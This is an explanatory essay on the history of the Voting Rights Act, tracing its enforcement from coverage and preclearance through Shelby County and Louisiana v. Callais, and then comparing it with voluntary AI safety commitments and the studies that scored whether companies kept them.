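A covered place could end its coverage by persuading the court in Washington that it had not used a test to discriminate in the previous five years. A few isolated incidents did not count against it if officials had corrected them promptly, and the Attorney General had to consent if he had no reason to doubt the claim. Alaska, three Arizona counties, Elmore County in Idaho and Wake County in North Carolina had ended their coverage by early 1967.

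In 1969 the Supreme Court refused to release Gaston County, North Carolina, from the Voting Rights Act's coverage. It ruled that reviving literacy tests could penalize Black residents for the inferior education they had received in the county's segregated schools. The ruling made it very hard for any southern state to leave coverage, even if it promised to run its tests fairly.

The exit rule also set the Act's original time limit. Since the Act suspended tests in August 1965, a state that obeyed it could expect to show five years without them in August 1970. In 1970 Congress extended the period to ten years, added the 1968 election to the formula, which brought in three boroughs of New York City, and suspended literacy tests nationwide. In 1975 it made that ban permanent and extended coverage to places with large language minorities that had held English-only elections. It renewed preclearance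 for 25 years in 1982 and again in 2006. Yet the formula still relied on voting patterns from 1964, 1968 or 1972, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Voting Rights Act of 1965* notes, and the Supreme Court struck it down for that reason in 2013.

### Whether Congress could do this

South Carolina challenged the Act almost at once, with the support of five other southern states. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, decided in March 1966, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld every provision that was properly before it. Chief Justice Warren wrote that Congress could use "any rational means" to enforce the ban on racial discrimination in voting, a standard much like the one Chief Justice John Marshall had set in 1819 for Congress's other powers. Congress could therefore prescribe remedies itself rather than pass a general ban and leave the remedies to judges.

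He then asked whether these particular means were rational. Delay had until then nearly always helped the state, and after almost a century of resistance, Congress could decide to shift "the advantage of time and inertia" from the people who discriminated to their victims.

South Carolina also complained that the Act treated states unequally. Warren replied that the equality of states concerned the terms on which they joined the Union, and that Congress could concentrate on the places where it had found the problem. He conceded that the formula missed some places with other kinds of discrimination and might cover some with none. But he said Congress did not have to solve the whole problem at once, and places that had not discriminated could use the Act's exit procedure. He thought it was fair to put the burden of proof on them because they knew best what their own officials had done.

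Warren was more cautious about preclearance. He conceded that it might be "an uncommon exercise of congressional power" but said exceptional conditions justified it, because some of these states had written new rules purely to get around court orders. Preclearance was so broad that South Carolina technically needed approval for a 1965 change that kept its polls open an hour later, until 7 p.m.

Justice Hugo Black of Alabama agreed with his colleagues about the tests, the examiners and the formula, but dissented on preclearance for two reasons. The Constitution lets federal courts decide only actual disputes, and he did not see how there could be a dispute over a law that had not taken effect. His "more basic objection" was that states would have to "beg federal authorities to approve" their laws, which made them look like "little more than conquered provinces". The framers had repeatedly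 voted down a federal veto over state laws. If Congress could require advance approval for voting laws, he warned, it could do so for laws on any subject.

Black was right that this was a drastic departure. Federal courts normally strike down state laws after they take effect, and he wanted to keep that practice. But he thought Section 5 was "of very minor importance", because the Attorney General had ample power to protect voters without it. That power was largely the power to bring the kind of lawsuit that had achieved so little in Dallas County. Black didn't say what should be done about a state that loses a case and immediately passes another law.

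### The rolls before and after

Much of the evidence on what happened next comes from the Commission on Civil Rights, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 1957. Its six members could investigate complaints, study how well federal policy worked and report to the President and Congress, but the Justice Department was responsible for enforcement. This left the Commission free to criticize the department, which it did. It repeatedly urged the government to encourage Black southerners to register. John Doar, who ran the department's Civil Rights Division, answered that the government had no business doing so. He also wanted a county to have at least a thousand potential new Black voters before he would send an examiner.

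*Political Participation* (1968), a report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, draws on staff visits to 55 counties in ten southern states and compiles registration figures from before the Act and from 1966 or 1967. The table shows the percentage of voting-age residents who were registered. The Commission counted all nonwhite residents together, but nearly all of them in these states were Black.

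| State | Nonwhite, before | Nonwhite, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Covered* | | | | |
| Alabama | 19.3 | 51.6 | 69.2 | 89.6 |
| Georgia | 27.4 | 52.6 | 62.6 | 80.3 |
| Louisiana | 31.6 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 93.1 |
| Mississippi | 6.7 | 59.8 | 69.9 | 91.5 |
| South Carolina | 37.3 | 51.2 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| Virginia | 38.3 | 55.6 | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| *Partly covered* | | | | |
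| North Carolina | 46.8 | 51.3 | 96.8 | 83.0 |
| *Not covered* | | | | |
| Arkansas | 40.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 | 72.4 |
| Florida | 51.2 | 63.6 | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Tennessee | 69.5 | 71.7 | 72.9 | 80.6 |

The often-quoted rise in Mississippi's Black registration rate from 6.7 to 59.8 percent rests partly on a guess. The race of 176,099 registered voters was unknown, so the Commission assumed that three-quarters of those who registered before the Act were white and three-quarters of those who registered afterward were Black. Counting none of the unknown voters as Black gives 41.1 percent, which is best read as a minimum. Even that is about six times the earlier rate, reached in under three years. A later estimate of 62.2 percent for 1971–72 suggests that the Commission's guess was reasonable.

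All these figures are rough, because registrars often left dead people and people who had moved away on the rolls. Before the Act, Holmes County, Mississippi, listed 4,800 white voters, more than the number of white residents of voting age in the 1960 census. It also listed 20 Black voters. By the end of 1967 it listed 5,844 Black voters.

White registration rose too, by about 20 percentage points in Alabama and Mississippi, so the racial gap narrowed more slowly than Black registration rose. Across the seven states that the Act covered wholly or partly, the gap fell from 44 points before the Act to 27 in 1967 and 11 in 1971–72. By November 1988 it was under 7 points in Alabama and Mississippi, and in Louisiana Black registration was 2 points higher than white, according to the Justice Department's *Introduction To Federal Voting Rights Laws*.

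Between the presidential elections of 1964 and 1968, turnout also rose by 19 percentage points in Mississippi and 17 in Alabama. It hardly changed in Georgia and fell by a point nationally. These figures include voters of every race, and some of the rise probably came from white supporters of George Wallace, the segregationist former governor of Alabama, who ran for President in 1968.

### How much of this was the Act?

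Other changes in the South could also have raised Black registration. In 1965 the civil rights movement was at its height, private groups were running registration drives, and poll taxes were ending. Most of these changes also reached the Southern states outside the Act's coverage formula, so those states provide a rough comparison. Black registration rose by an average of 28 percentage points in the six fully covered states and by 12 in Arkansas, Florida and Tennessee. (With Mississippi's lower figure, the first average is 25.) The comparison somewhat overstates the Act's effect, because the uncovered states started from a higher level and had less room to grow.

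Black registration in Arkansas rose by 22 points, almost as much as in Georgia, even though the formula didn't cover Arkansas. The state had abolished its poll tax in 1964, and registration campaigns by its Republican Party and nonpartisan groups signed up nearly 20,000 Black voters, close to half the increase. So factors other than the formula could have large effects. But the end of the poll tax can't account for the gains in Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina, which had all dropped theirs by the early 1950s.

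Registration drives are a more serious rival. The Voter Education Project, a private organization that supported such drives across the South, compared counties a year after the Act passed. The Commission reproduced its figures for the percentage of Black residents on the rolls:

| Counties with | Alabama | Mississippi | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners and a drive | 69.5 | 51.7 | 67.0 |
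| Examiners only | 63.7 | 41.2 | 71.4 |
| A drive only | 57.6 | 34.9 | 51.6 |
| Neither | 45.4 | 24.2 | 48.8 |

Examiners appear to have made more difference than drives in all three states, and the combination worked best in Alabama and Mississippi. The study did not control for other differences between the counties, and some of its groups were small (South Carolina had only two counties with examiners). But the government generally sent examiners to the counties with the worst records, which should have made those counties look worse in the comparison.

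The registration drives clearly mattered. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reviewed the Act's first months and found that fewer people applied to register after civil rights workers returned to their schools and jobs. Fear of violence or of losing a job kept others away. But organizers had worked in Mississippi for years before 1965, at great risk, and Black registration there was still below 7 percent. Most likely, the drives brought people to the registrar's office and the Act stopped the registrar from turning them away.

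Local registrars registered most of the new voters. Federal examiners had listed about 158,000 people by the end of 1967, while the Justice Department estimated that local officials had added about 416,000 Black voters by May 1967. Some of those officials were willing to obey a clear law, and others wanted to keep examiners out. The circuit clerk of Sunflower County, Mississippi, was among those who told the Commission that the threat of examiners alone prompted local registrars to act.

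Economists have since tried to isolate the Act's effects. In *Valuing the Vote* (2014), Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington studied the end of literacy tests by comparing counties before and after 1965, counties with large and small Black populations, and southern states that lost a literacy test with southern states that had none. Combining these comparisons should remove the effect of anything that influenced the whole South equally, such as television coverage of Selma. They found that turnout rose most in heavily Black counties in the states that had lost their tests, and that state governments then shifted money toward those counties. A 10 percent increase in a county's turnout went with roughly a 10 percent increase in the funds it received from the state.

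This is good evidence that the new votes affected people's lives, and it is hard to explain by a general change in southern attitudes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ending literacy tests in particular. The states that lost their tests also got examiners and preclearance, and organizers had concentrated on several of them, so the estimate probably measures the combined effect.

Black southerners also began to win elections. The seven states had well under 100 Black elected officials before the Act, 156 in February 1968 and 963 in April 1974, although that was still a small share of all offices. In Selma, Sheriff James Clark, whose men had attacked the marchers, lost his office to a moderate in 1966.

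### Did preclearance do anything?

For five years preclearance did very little. From 1965 to 1969 covered places submitted just 18 redistricting plans, 17 changes to polling places and five annexations, according to the Justice Department's *Section 5 Changes by Type and Year*. They had certainly changed more rules than that, but many officials did not submit their changes, and the department issued no regulations on how to do it until 1971. The *Allen* decision, the new regulations and redistricting after the 1970 census then sharply increased submissions. Annexations submitted rose from six in 1970 to 256 in 1971, and redistricting plans from 25 to 201, according to *Section 5 Changes By Type And Year (70-79)*. *Section 5 Changes By Type And Year* lists 126,751 polling-place changes, 111,872 annexations and 11,603 redistricting plans submitted by 2013.

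The Attorney General objected to very few of these changes. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that the share drawing an objection fell steadily over the decades, to less than 0.1 percent between 1995 and 2004. The legal scholars Pildes and Tokaji counted 76 objections from 2000 onward, including 39 to redistricting and 20 to methods of election, such as countywide voting. By then the department was objecting mostly to changes that affected how much a vote counted, and much less often to changes that affected whether a person could vote.

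A low objection rate can mean that preclearance had become unnecessary or that it was working. If officials expect an objection, they may never adopt the rule. Shortly before an election in which Black candidates were expected to make a strong challenge, Bessemer, Alabama, withdrew an increase in candidate fees rather than submit it. A voting-rights lawyer told the Commission that Virginia's attorney general screened local changes and stopped the objectionable ones before they reached Washington. But the count of objections misses changes nobody submitted. In 1974 many counties had never submitted anything, and the Commission's spot checks found new rules that had gone into use without review.

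Turnout is a better test of preclearance's effect than the number of objections. Desmond Ang's *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (2019) studies the 1975 expansion of coverage, which extended preclearance to much of the country outside the Deep South, including all of Texas. It compares changes in turnout in newly covered places with changes in places that remained uncovered, and estimates that preclearance raised turnout by 4 to 8 percentage points in the long run, mainly through lasting gains among minority voters. That is a large increase for a procedure that rarely ended in an objection, and it supports the view that much of its effect came from deterrence.

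The estimate may not reflect preclearance alone, because the 1975 amendments also required many of the same places to provide ballots and other election materials in languages besides English, which could have raised turnout by itself. The estimate also comes from places that Congress added ten years after the original Act, so it doesn't show how much preclearance contributed in Alabama or Mississippi. Ang also found that support for Democratic candidates fell sharply in the newly covered areas, which he attributes to a backlash among racially conservative white voters.

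## What happened when the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act?

The wording of the Fifteenth Amendment has not changed since 1870, but the Voting Rights Act now does much less to enforce it than it did in 2012. The Supreme Court ended nearly all preclearance in 2013. It made burdensome voting procedures harder to challenge in 2021, and in April 2026 it did the same for district maps that weaken minority votes. The Court mostly weakened the provisions that Congress had written to catch new methods of discrimination. The bans on literacy tests, poll taxes and intimidation survive, so a state cannot bring back the methods of 1901.

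### A formula from 1972

Congress renewed preclearance in 2006, by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate, but kept a coverage formula based on data no newer than 1972. In 2009 the Supreme Court heard a challenge from a Texas utility district. It avoided the constitutional question but expressed serious doubts about whether the Act was still valid. Congress did not act on this warning, and in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) the Court struck down the formula by 5 votes to 4.

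Chief Justice John Roberts began by calling the requirement that states get federal permission "a drastic departure from basic principles of federalism". Applying it only to some states, he wrote, was an equally dramatic departure from the principle of equal state sovereignty. He gave that principle a wider scope than Chief Justice Warren had in 1966.

Roberts accepted that conditions in 1965 had justified strong measures, but said "current burdens" now had to match "current needs". By 2004 the racial gaps in registration and turnout had largely closed in the covered states, and the literacy tests in the formula had been illegal nationwide for decades. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* quotes him as calling it "irrational" to distinguish between states on the basis of "40-year-old data". Congress had collected thousands of pages of newer evidence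 before the 2006 renewal, but had not used any of it to decide which places to cover.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Shelby County v. Holder*, replied that Congress had renewed the law to complete the gains and prevent backsliding. She argued that high registration was what a working law should produce, and that ending preclearance because it had worked was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". She also cited evidence that the covered places had less than a quarter of the country's population but accounted for 56 percent of successful lawsuits under Section 2, the Act's nationwide ban on discrimination.

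That figure suggests that the old formula still picked out roughly the right places, which is a good answer to the charge that it was irrational. But it also shows that Congress could have written a formula based on recent violations, which would have covered many of the same states and been much easier to defend.

The majority did not rule on preclearance itself, although Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck that down too. Ginsburg pointed out that without a formula the requirement "is immobilized". A federal court can still impose preclearance on a place after finding that it violated the Constitution, but courts have rarely done so.

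Within hours of the decision, Texas's attorney general announced that the state would enforce a photo-identification law that judges in Washington had refused to preclear in 2012. North Carolina's legislature soon passed a law that cut early voting, ended same-day registration and required photo identification. A federal appeals court struck down those provisions in 2016 because they targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision", but by then the state had already held a general election under parts of the law.

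### Why Congress never replaced it

Roberts had invited Congress to write a new formula based on current conditions. The main attempt was a bill later named after John Lewis, the congressman whom state troopers had beaten at Selma in 1965. It would have covered a state with 15 or more voting-rights violations in the previous 25 years, or 10 if the state government had committed at least one of them. The 25-year period moved forward every year, so places would have entered and left coverage without a new act of Congress.

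The House passed the Lewis bill by 219 votes to 212 in August 2021. In the Senate it got 50 votes that November but needed 60 to end debate. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was the only Republican in favor. Democrats then tried to change the 60-vote rule, but two of their own senators refused.

The Senate renewed the law by 98 votes to 0 in 2006, but Congress could not repair it after the Court struck down the coverage formula in 2013. In 2006 senators could vote for preclearance without deciding which places it should cover, because the list already existed. After 2013 any bill to restore preclearance had to create a new list. Most of the states likely to be on it had Republican governments, and the two parties had moved further apart on voting rules. Leaving the formula alone had made renewal easy in 2006, but it also gave the Court its reason to strike the formula down.

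Any law that identifies its targets by a fixed measurement can become outdated in this way. A statute that defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it will also need updating. But an outdated threshold is more likely to leave dangerous models uncovered than to get the statute struck down, because companies have no equivalent of the states' claim to equal sovereignty.

### Did minority turnout fall?

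If preclearance had been holding back discrimination, its loss should have reduced minority voting in the places it used to cover. Researchers disagree about whether that happened.

In their 2021 working paper, *Throwing Away the Umbrella*, Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White compared how turnout changed after the decision in formerly covered places and in places that preclearance had never covered. This comparison cancels out nationwide influences, such as Barack Obama's absence from the ballot after 2012. They found no clear fall in Black or Hispanic turnout. Kyle Raze's *Voting Rights and the Resilience of Black Turnout* (2022) also found no sign that the decision had widened the gap between Black and white turnout in the formerly covered states.

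The Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy organization that supports restoring preclearance, reached a different conclusion in *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout* (2024). Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange used nearly a billion voter-file records from elections between 2008 and 2022 and found that the racial turnout gap had widened in most of the country, but almost twice as fast in formerly covered places as in places with similar populations and economies.

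Komisarchik and White's findings are compatible with the Brennan Center's, because minority turnout can hold steady or rise while white turnout rises faster. Raze studied the turnout gap, so his disagreement with the Brennan Center is more direct. Timing may explain some of it, since both of the earlier papers appeared before the 2022 elections, and the effects of closed polling places or stricter registration rules could accumulate over several elections. Desmond Ang's study of the 1975 expansion likewise found that preclearance raised turnout mainly in the long run. The choice of comparison places also matters, because most covered places were in the South and no other region matches it perfectly.

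New voting restrictions can also prompt civil rights groups to work harder to get people to the polls. Turnout may then stay the same even though voting takes more time and effort.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the strongest predictions of 2013, that minority turnout would collapse, but it doesn't rule out a slower, relative decline. Turnout is also a poor measure of preclearance's effects, because by then preclearance mostly protected how much a vote counted. When a legislature splits up a district, its Black voters can still vote and are still counted in the turnout figures, even if their votes now count for less.

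### How Congress rejected an intent test

After *Shelby County*, most challenges to discriminatory rules had to rely on Section 2. It applied nationwide and had no formula that could become outdated, but a challenger had to sue and win. Its original 1965 wording closely followed the Fifteenth Amendment's, which raised the question of whether a voter had to prove that officials meant to discriminate.

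Mobile, Alabama, elected its three city commissioners citywide. Black residents made up 35 percent of the population but had never elected a candidate of their choice. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), four Supreme Court justices concluded that Section 2 merely restated the Fifteenth Amendment, and that the Amendment banned only purposeful discrimination. Under this intent test, Mobile's Black voters had no case, because they could register and vote freely. Private plaintiffs filed 60 suits over vote dilution, the weakening of a group's votes, in the year before the decision and 10 in the year after. Justice Elena Kagan cited these figures in her dissent in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

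Congress rewrote Section 2 in 1982. The House replaced a ban on rules used "to deny or abridge" the vote with a ban on rules that have that result. Senator Orrin Hatch and his allies feared that judges would then require each racial group to hold seats in proportion to its population. Senator Bob Dole found a compromise under which a violation would occur when, considering all the circumstances, members of a racial group had "less opportunity" than other voters to take part in politics and elect their preferred representatives. The text also ruled out any right to proportional representation. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, and President Reagan signed it.

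A Senate committee preferred this results test partly because legislators who had discriminated on purpose could leave "a false trail" of innocent explanations in the official record. The committee also thought that intent was the wrong thing to test, because what mattered was whether minority voters had an equal chance.

In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Supreme Court set out how courts should apply the new text in dilution cases. Challengers first had to show that the minority group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district, that its members voted alike, and that the white majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat the group's preferred candidates. If they proved all this, the judge examined local conditions, including any history of discrimination, to decide whether elections were equally open.

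The Court first cut back the results test in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), which concerned two Arizona voting rules. One discarded ballots cast in the wrong precinct, and the other stopped most people from collecting someone else's mail ballot. Among people who voted on election day in 2016, about 1 percent of Black, Hispanic and Native American voters cast ballots in the wrong precinct, compared with about 0.5 percent of others. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for six justices, considered this difference small. He told judges to weigh the size of the burden, the state's reasons for the rule, and whether such rules had been common in 1982. Kagan objected that the precinct rule was twice as likely to discard a minority voter's ballot. She wrote in 2026 that no Section 2 suit against this kind of restriction had succeeded since *Brnovich*.

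### Louisiana's second district

About a third of Louisiana's people are Black. After the 2020 census, its legislature drew six congressional districts, only one with a Black majority. A federal judge held in 2022 that the map probably violated Section 2. The legislature eventually drew a second majority-Black district, which ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Its shape protected three important Republican members of Congress. Another group of voters then sued, arguing that the new district violated the Fourteenth Amendment because a state may not sort voters by race without a compelling reason.

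On April 29, 2026, six justices agreed with them in *Callais*. Alito wrote that obeying Section 2 could be a compelling reason, but that Section 2, properly understood, had never required the second district. A state violates Section 2 only when the evidence supports "a strong inference" that it drew districts to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

The Court kept the *Gingles* steps but changed what a challenger must prove at each one:

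| Step | Before *Callais* | After *Callais* |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative map | Shows a reasonable district with a minority majority | Must also ignore race and meet all the state's lawful goals, including partisan ones |
| Voting patterns | Minority and white voters back different candidates | Party loyalty must not explain the difference |
| Local conditions | Past and present discrimination and its effects | Mainly intentional discrimination today |

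The second and third columns differ most where race and party overlap. Kagan imagined a circular district, 90 percent Black and mostly Democratic, in the middle of a state that is otherwise 90 percent white and mostly Republican. The legislature splits the circle among six mostly white districts. This was a clear violation under the old test, but the state can now reply that it wanted six safe Republican seats. The challengers must then produce a map that also has six such seats, which is impossible if one district has a Black majority.

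Alito's best argument is that the old test conflicted with the Fourteenth Amendment. Judges applying the test told states to create districts with racial majorities, while the amendment made it suspect for a state to draw districts by race. He was also right that party had become hard to separate from race. When *Gingles* arose, white Democrats in North Carolina were refusing to vote for Black Democrats, which party loyalty could not explain. Today a legislature might split up Black voters because they are Black or because they vote for Democrats, and the Court held in 2019 that federal judges cannot hear complaints about partisan maps. Alito added that challengers can now use computers to search millions of possible maps for one that satisfies the state's goals.

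He also pointed to progress, noting that Black turnout had exceeded white turnout in two of the last five presidential elections. Nationally, those were the 2008 and 2012 elections, when Obama was running and preclearance was still in force, so they provide little evidence about the years since *Shelby County*.

Kagan has the stronger case on the meaning of the statute. Congress wrote "results" into Section 2 specifically to get rid of an intent test. Alito insisted that his reading "does not demand a finding of intentional discrimination", but it does require a strong inference of intent, which is very close to such a finding. Three years earlier, in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), the Court had reaffirmed the old test and held that Congress could ban voting practices with discriminatory effects. Alito said that case was different because Alabama had not defended its map as partisan.

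### How the Amendment came to limit the Act

Alito also made a constitutional argument, which has larger consequences. Warren had let Congress use "any rational means" to enforce the Amendment, but Alito required "congruence and proportionality" between the wrong and the remedy. The Court had created that test in *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), a case about religious freedom and the Fourteenth Amendment. Under it, judges first define the constitutional wrong and then compare the statute with it. Alito reasoned that because the Fifteenth Amendment bans only purposeful discrimination, a law against unequal effects alone would create a new right instead of enforcing the existing one.

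Kagan agreed that the Amendment itself prohibits only purposeful discrimination. But she argued that a ban on discriminatory effects is a sensible way to catch a purpose that officials hide, and the Court had accepted this reasoning in 1980 when it upheld preclearance against a challenge from Rome, Georgia. Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026), a sharply critical commentary, adds that *Boerne* allowed Congress to prohibit some conduct that is constitutional. The Court's example there was the nationwide ban on literacy tests, although it had earlier held that such tests were lawful unless a state adopted them to discriminate.

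This is a serious problem for the majority. For 75 years, southern registrars had used the literacy test, which was lawful, for an unlawful purpose. That history shows why Congress might need to ban more than the Amendment does.

After *Callais*, keeping a law up to date looks like weaker protection than *Shelby County* seemed to suggest. As Kagan pointed out, Section 2 stayed current without being amended, because a challenger had to prove that voters were racially divided and geographically concentrated at the time of the suit. The law would stop applying wherever those conditions disappeared, and the number of successful dilution suits had fallen every decade since 1982. The Court narrowed Section 2 anyway, because a statute that rests on a constitutional principle can reach only as far as judges think the principle allows.

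That makes the decision hard to reverse. Congress answered *Bolden* by rewriting the statute, but if it simply restored the results test now, the Court would probably hold that Congress had exceeded its power. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) suggests measures that do not depend on race, such as independent redistricting commissions or a ban on mid-decade redistricting. Congress has wide authority over its own elections, but much less over elections for city councils and county boards, where many Section 2 cases began.

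### New maps before November

States acted within weeks of the ruling. The Supreme Court put its judgment into effect immediately, although Louisiana had already sent out mail ballots for its primary and some voters had returned them. Louisiana then adopted a map without the second majority-Black district. Tennessee also adopted a new congressional map for the November 2026 elections, and Just Security reported in June that Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina might do the same for the following elections.

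Alabama was an early test of how much evidence of intent would be enough. After the state lost *Allen v. Milligan* in 2023, its legislature passed a replacement map that still had only one majority-Black district, much as Oklahoma had replaced its grandfather clause in 1916. Three federal judges imposed a different map and later found that the legislature had intentionally diluted Black votes. The Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of *Callais*. They reviewed the record again and reached the same conclusion "with great reluctance and dismay", rejecting the argument that the legislature's goals had been partisan. On June 2 the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to let Alabama use the legislature's map.

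Appeals courts normally accept a trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. If two rounds of findings about intent were not enough to block a map, few challengers are likely to do better. Kagan's prediction that dilution claims would become nearly impossible to win looks sound so far.

### Who may sue?

Whether injured voters can sue under Section 2 could matter as much as the standard of proof. The section doesn't expressly give them that right, known as a private right of action, but for decades courts let them sue anyway, and they brought most of the cases. A group of former governors told the Supreme Court, in a brief quoted in States United's *Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians v. Howe*, that private plaintiffs had brought every case the Court had decided under the 1982 text. Judge Lavenski Smith of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for seven mainly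 Midwestern states, counted at least 182 successful Section 2 suits in forty years, of which only 15 were brought solely by the Attorney General.

Smith was dissenting in a 2023 case from Arkansas, in which the Eighth Circuit ruled that Section 2 gives private parties no right to sue because the Act expressly assigns enforcement to the Attorney General. Voters could still hope to use Section 1983, the Reconstruction law that lets people sue state officials over violations of federal rights. The Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa Indians, the Spirit Lake Tribe and several Native American voters had sued under it in North Dakota. After a four-day trial, a judge found that the state's 2021 legislative map denied Native voters an equal opportunity. According to the Native American Rights Fund (2026), whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, Native voters held two seats in the state House and none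 in the Senate, and either of the tribes' proposed maps would have been expected to give them three House seats and one Senate seat.

The Eighth Circuit reversed that decision in May 2025, holding that private plaintiffs could not enforce Section 2 through Section 1983 either. Only the federal government could then bring a Section 2 case in the circuit's seven states. The Supreme Court put the ruling on hold that July while the tribes appealed.

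On May 18, 2026, the justices set aside the Eighth Circuit's ruling and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Callais*. They did the same with a Mississippi case that raised the same question, as the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) records. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that *Callais* had nothing to do with who may sue. She would have reversed the Eighth Circuit at once, relying on *Morse v. Republican Party of Virginia* (1996), in which five justices agreed that private parties can sue under the Act. But *Morse* concerned the section on poll taxes, so the Eighth Circuit had not treated the justices' remarks about Section 2 as binding.

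The question therefore remains open nationally, and the 2023 ruling from Arkansas still stands. In June, the Court declined to review an Eighth Circuit ruling that went further, holding that private parties cannot enforce Section 208. That provision lets voters who are disabled or cannot read choose someone to help them vote. NPR's *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool* (2026) describes private lawsuits as a long-used way of protecting these voters.

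If only the Attorney General can sue, enforcement depends on the views of whoever holds the office, as it did in 1873 when Attorney General George Williams stopped most arrests under the Enforcement Acts. In *Callais*, the federal government first asked the Court to set aside the ruling against Louisiana's second majority-Black district, then asked it to uphold that ruling after a change of administration.

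On August 28, 2026, the North Dakota tribes asked the trial court to let them claim that the legislature violated the Constitution by discriminating on purpose. Section 1983 clearly covers constitutional claims, so this claim avoids the dispute over whether private parties can enforce Section 2. But it requires proof of intent, which Congress had tried to make unnecessary in 1982. The tribes had won their 2023 trial by showing the map's effect on Native voters.

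## What happens to AI safety commitments that nobody is charged with enforcing?

The Fifteenth Amendment kept its legal force through the decades when almost nobody enforced it, but most AI safety commitments have neither legal force nor an enforcer. Since 2023 developers have promised to test their models and hold back dangerous ones. A developer that breaks such a promise usually risks only criticism, although laws against deception may cover some false public statements. The first binding treaty on AI has not taken effect.

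### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight promises from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to search their own models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to have outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run a copy. They agreed to label AI-generated sound and images, reward people who report security flaws, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two promises, to study risks to society and to help tackle its greatest challenges, were so broad that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

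The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it created no way to monitor them. The promises remained in place after President Biden's executive order on AI ended with the change of administration, but there was still nobody to check whether the companies kept them.

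Academics eventually checked whether the companies had kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the promises' own wording. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

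The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff. Some parts of the promises fared far better than others:

| What the company promised to do | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
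| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Of the eight promises, the companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it lists average 17.)

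A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and describing defenses in detail might help a thief. Some signers also hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Other scores are too generous. The companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated content, mostly because those without sound or image models got the points automatically. The 53 percent figure is therefore better evidence of how much outsiders could confirm than of how much the companies did.

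It is also hard to tell whether the promises changed anyone's behavior. Every company reported what its models could do, but each had commercial reasons to do so anyway. The seven original signers averaged 69 percent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fit the promises better.

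The commitments were also vague. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, partly because the commitments did not specify what would satisfy them. Meta got the point for "protecting children" because it partners with child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If researchers who had studied the text closely disagreed about what it required, a government office charged with enforcing it would have struggled too.

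### Twenty companies in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Twenty companies signed, including the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. Each promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would define in advance what level of risk was intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached that level. In the extreme case, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also promised to publish a safety framework setting this out.

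That last promise to stop is serious and would be expensive to keep. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. An outsider can easily check only whether the framework exists. By late 2025 eight of the twenty signers, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a framework was the easiest promise on the list, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking it.

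It is hard to hold companies to the twelve frameworks that did appear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them for the nonprofit SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria, which drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. All the scores were low, though the paper allows that this may be natural in a young field, since other industries have had decades to develop their methods. More damagingly, it also found that many of the commitments are so vague that a reader cannot predict what the company would do, or tell afterward whether it kept its word.

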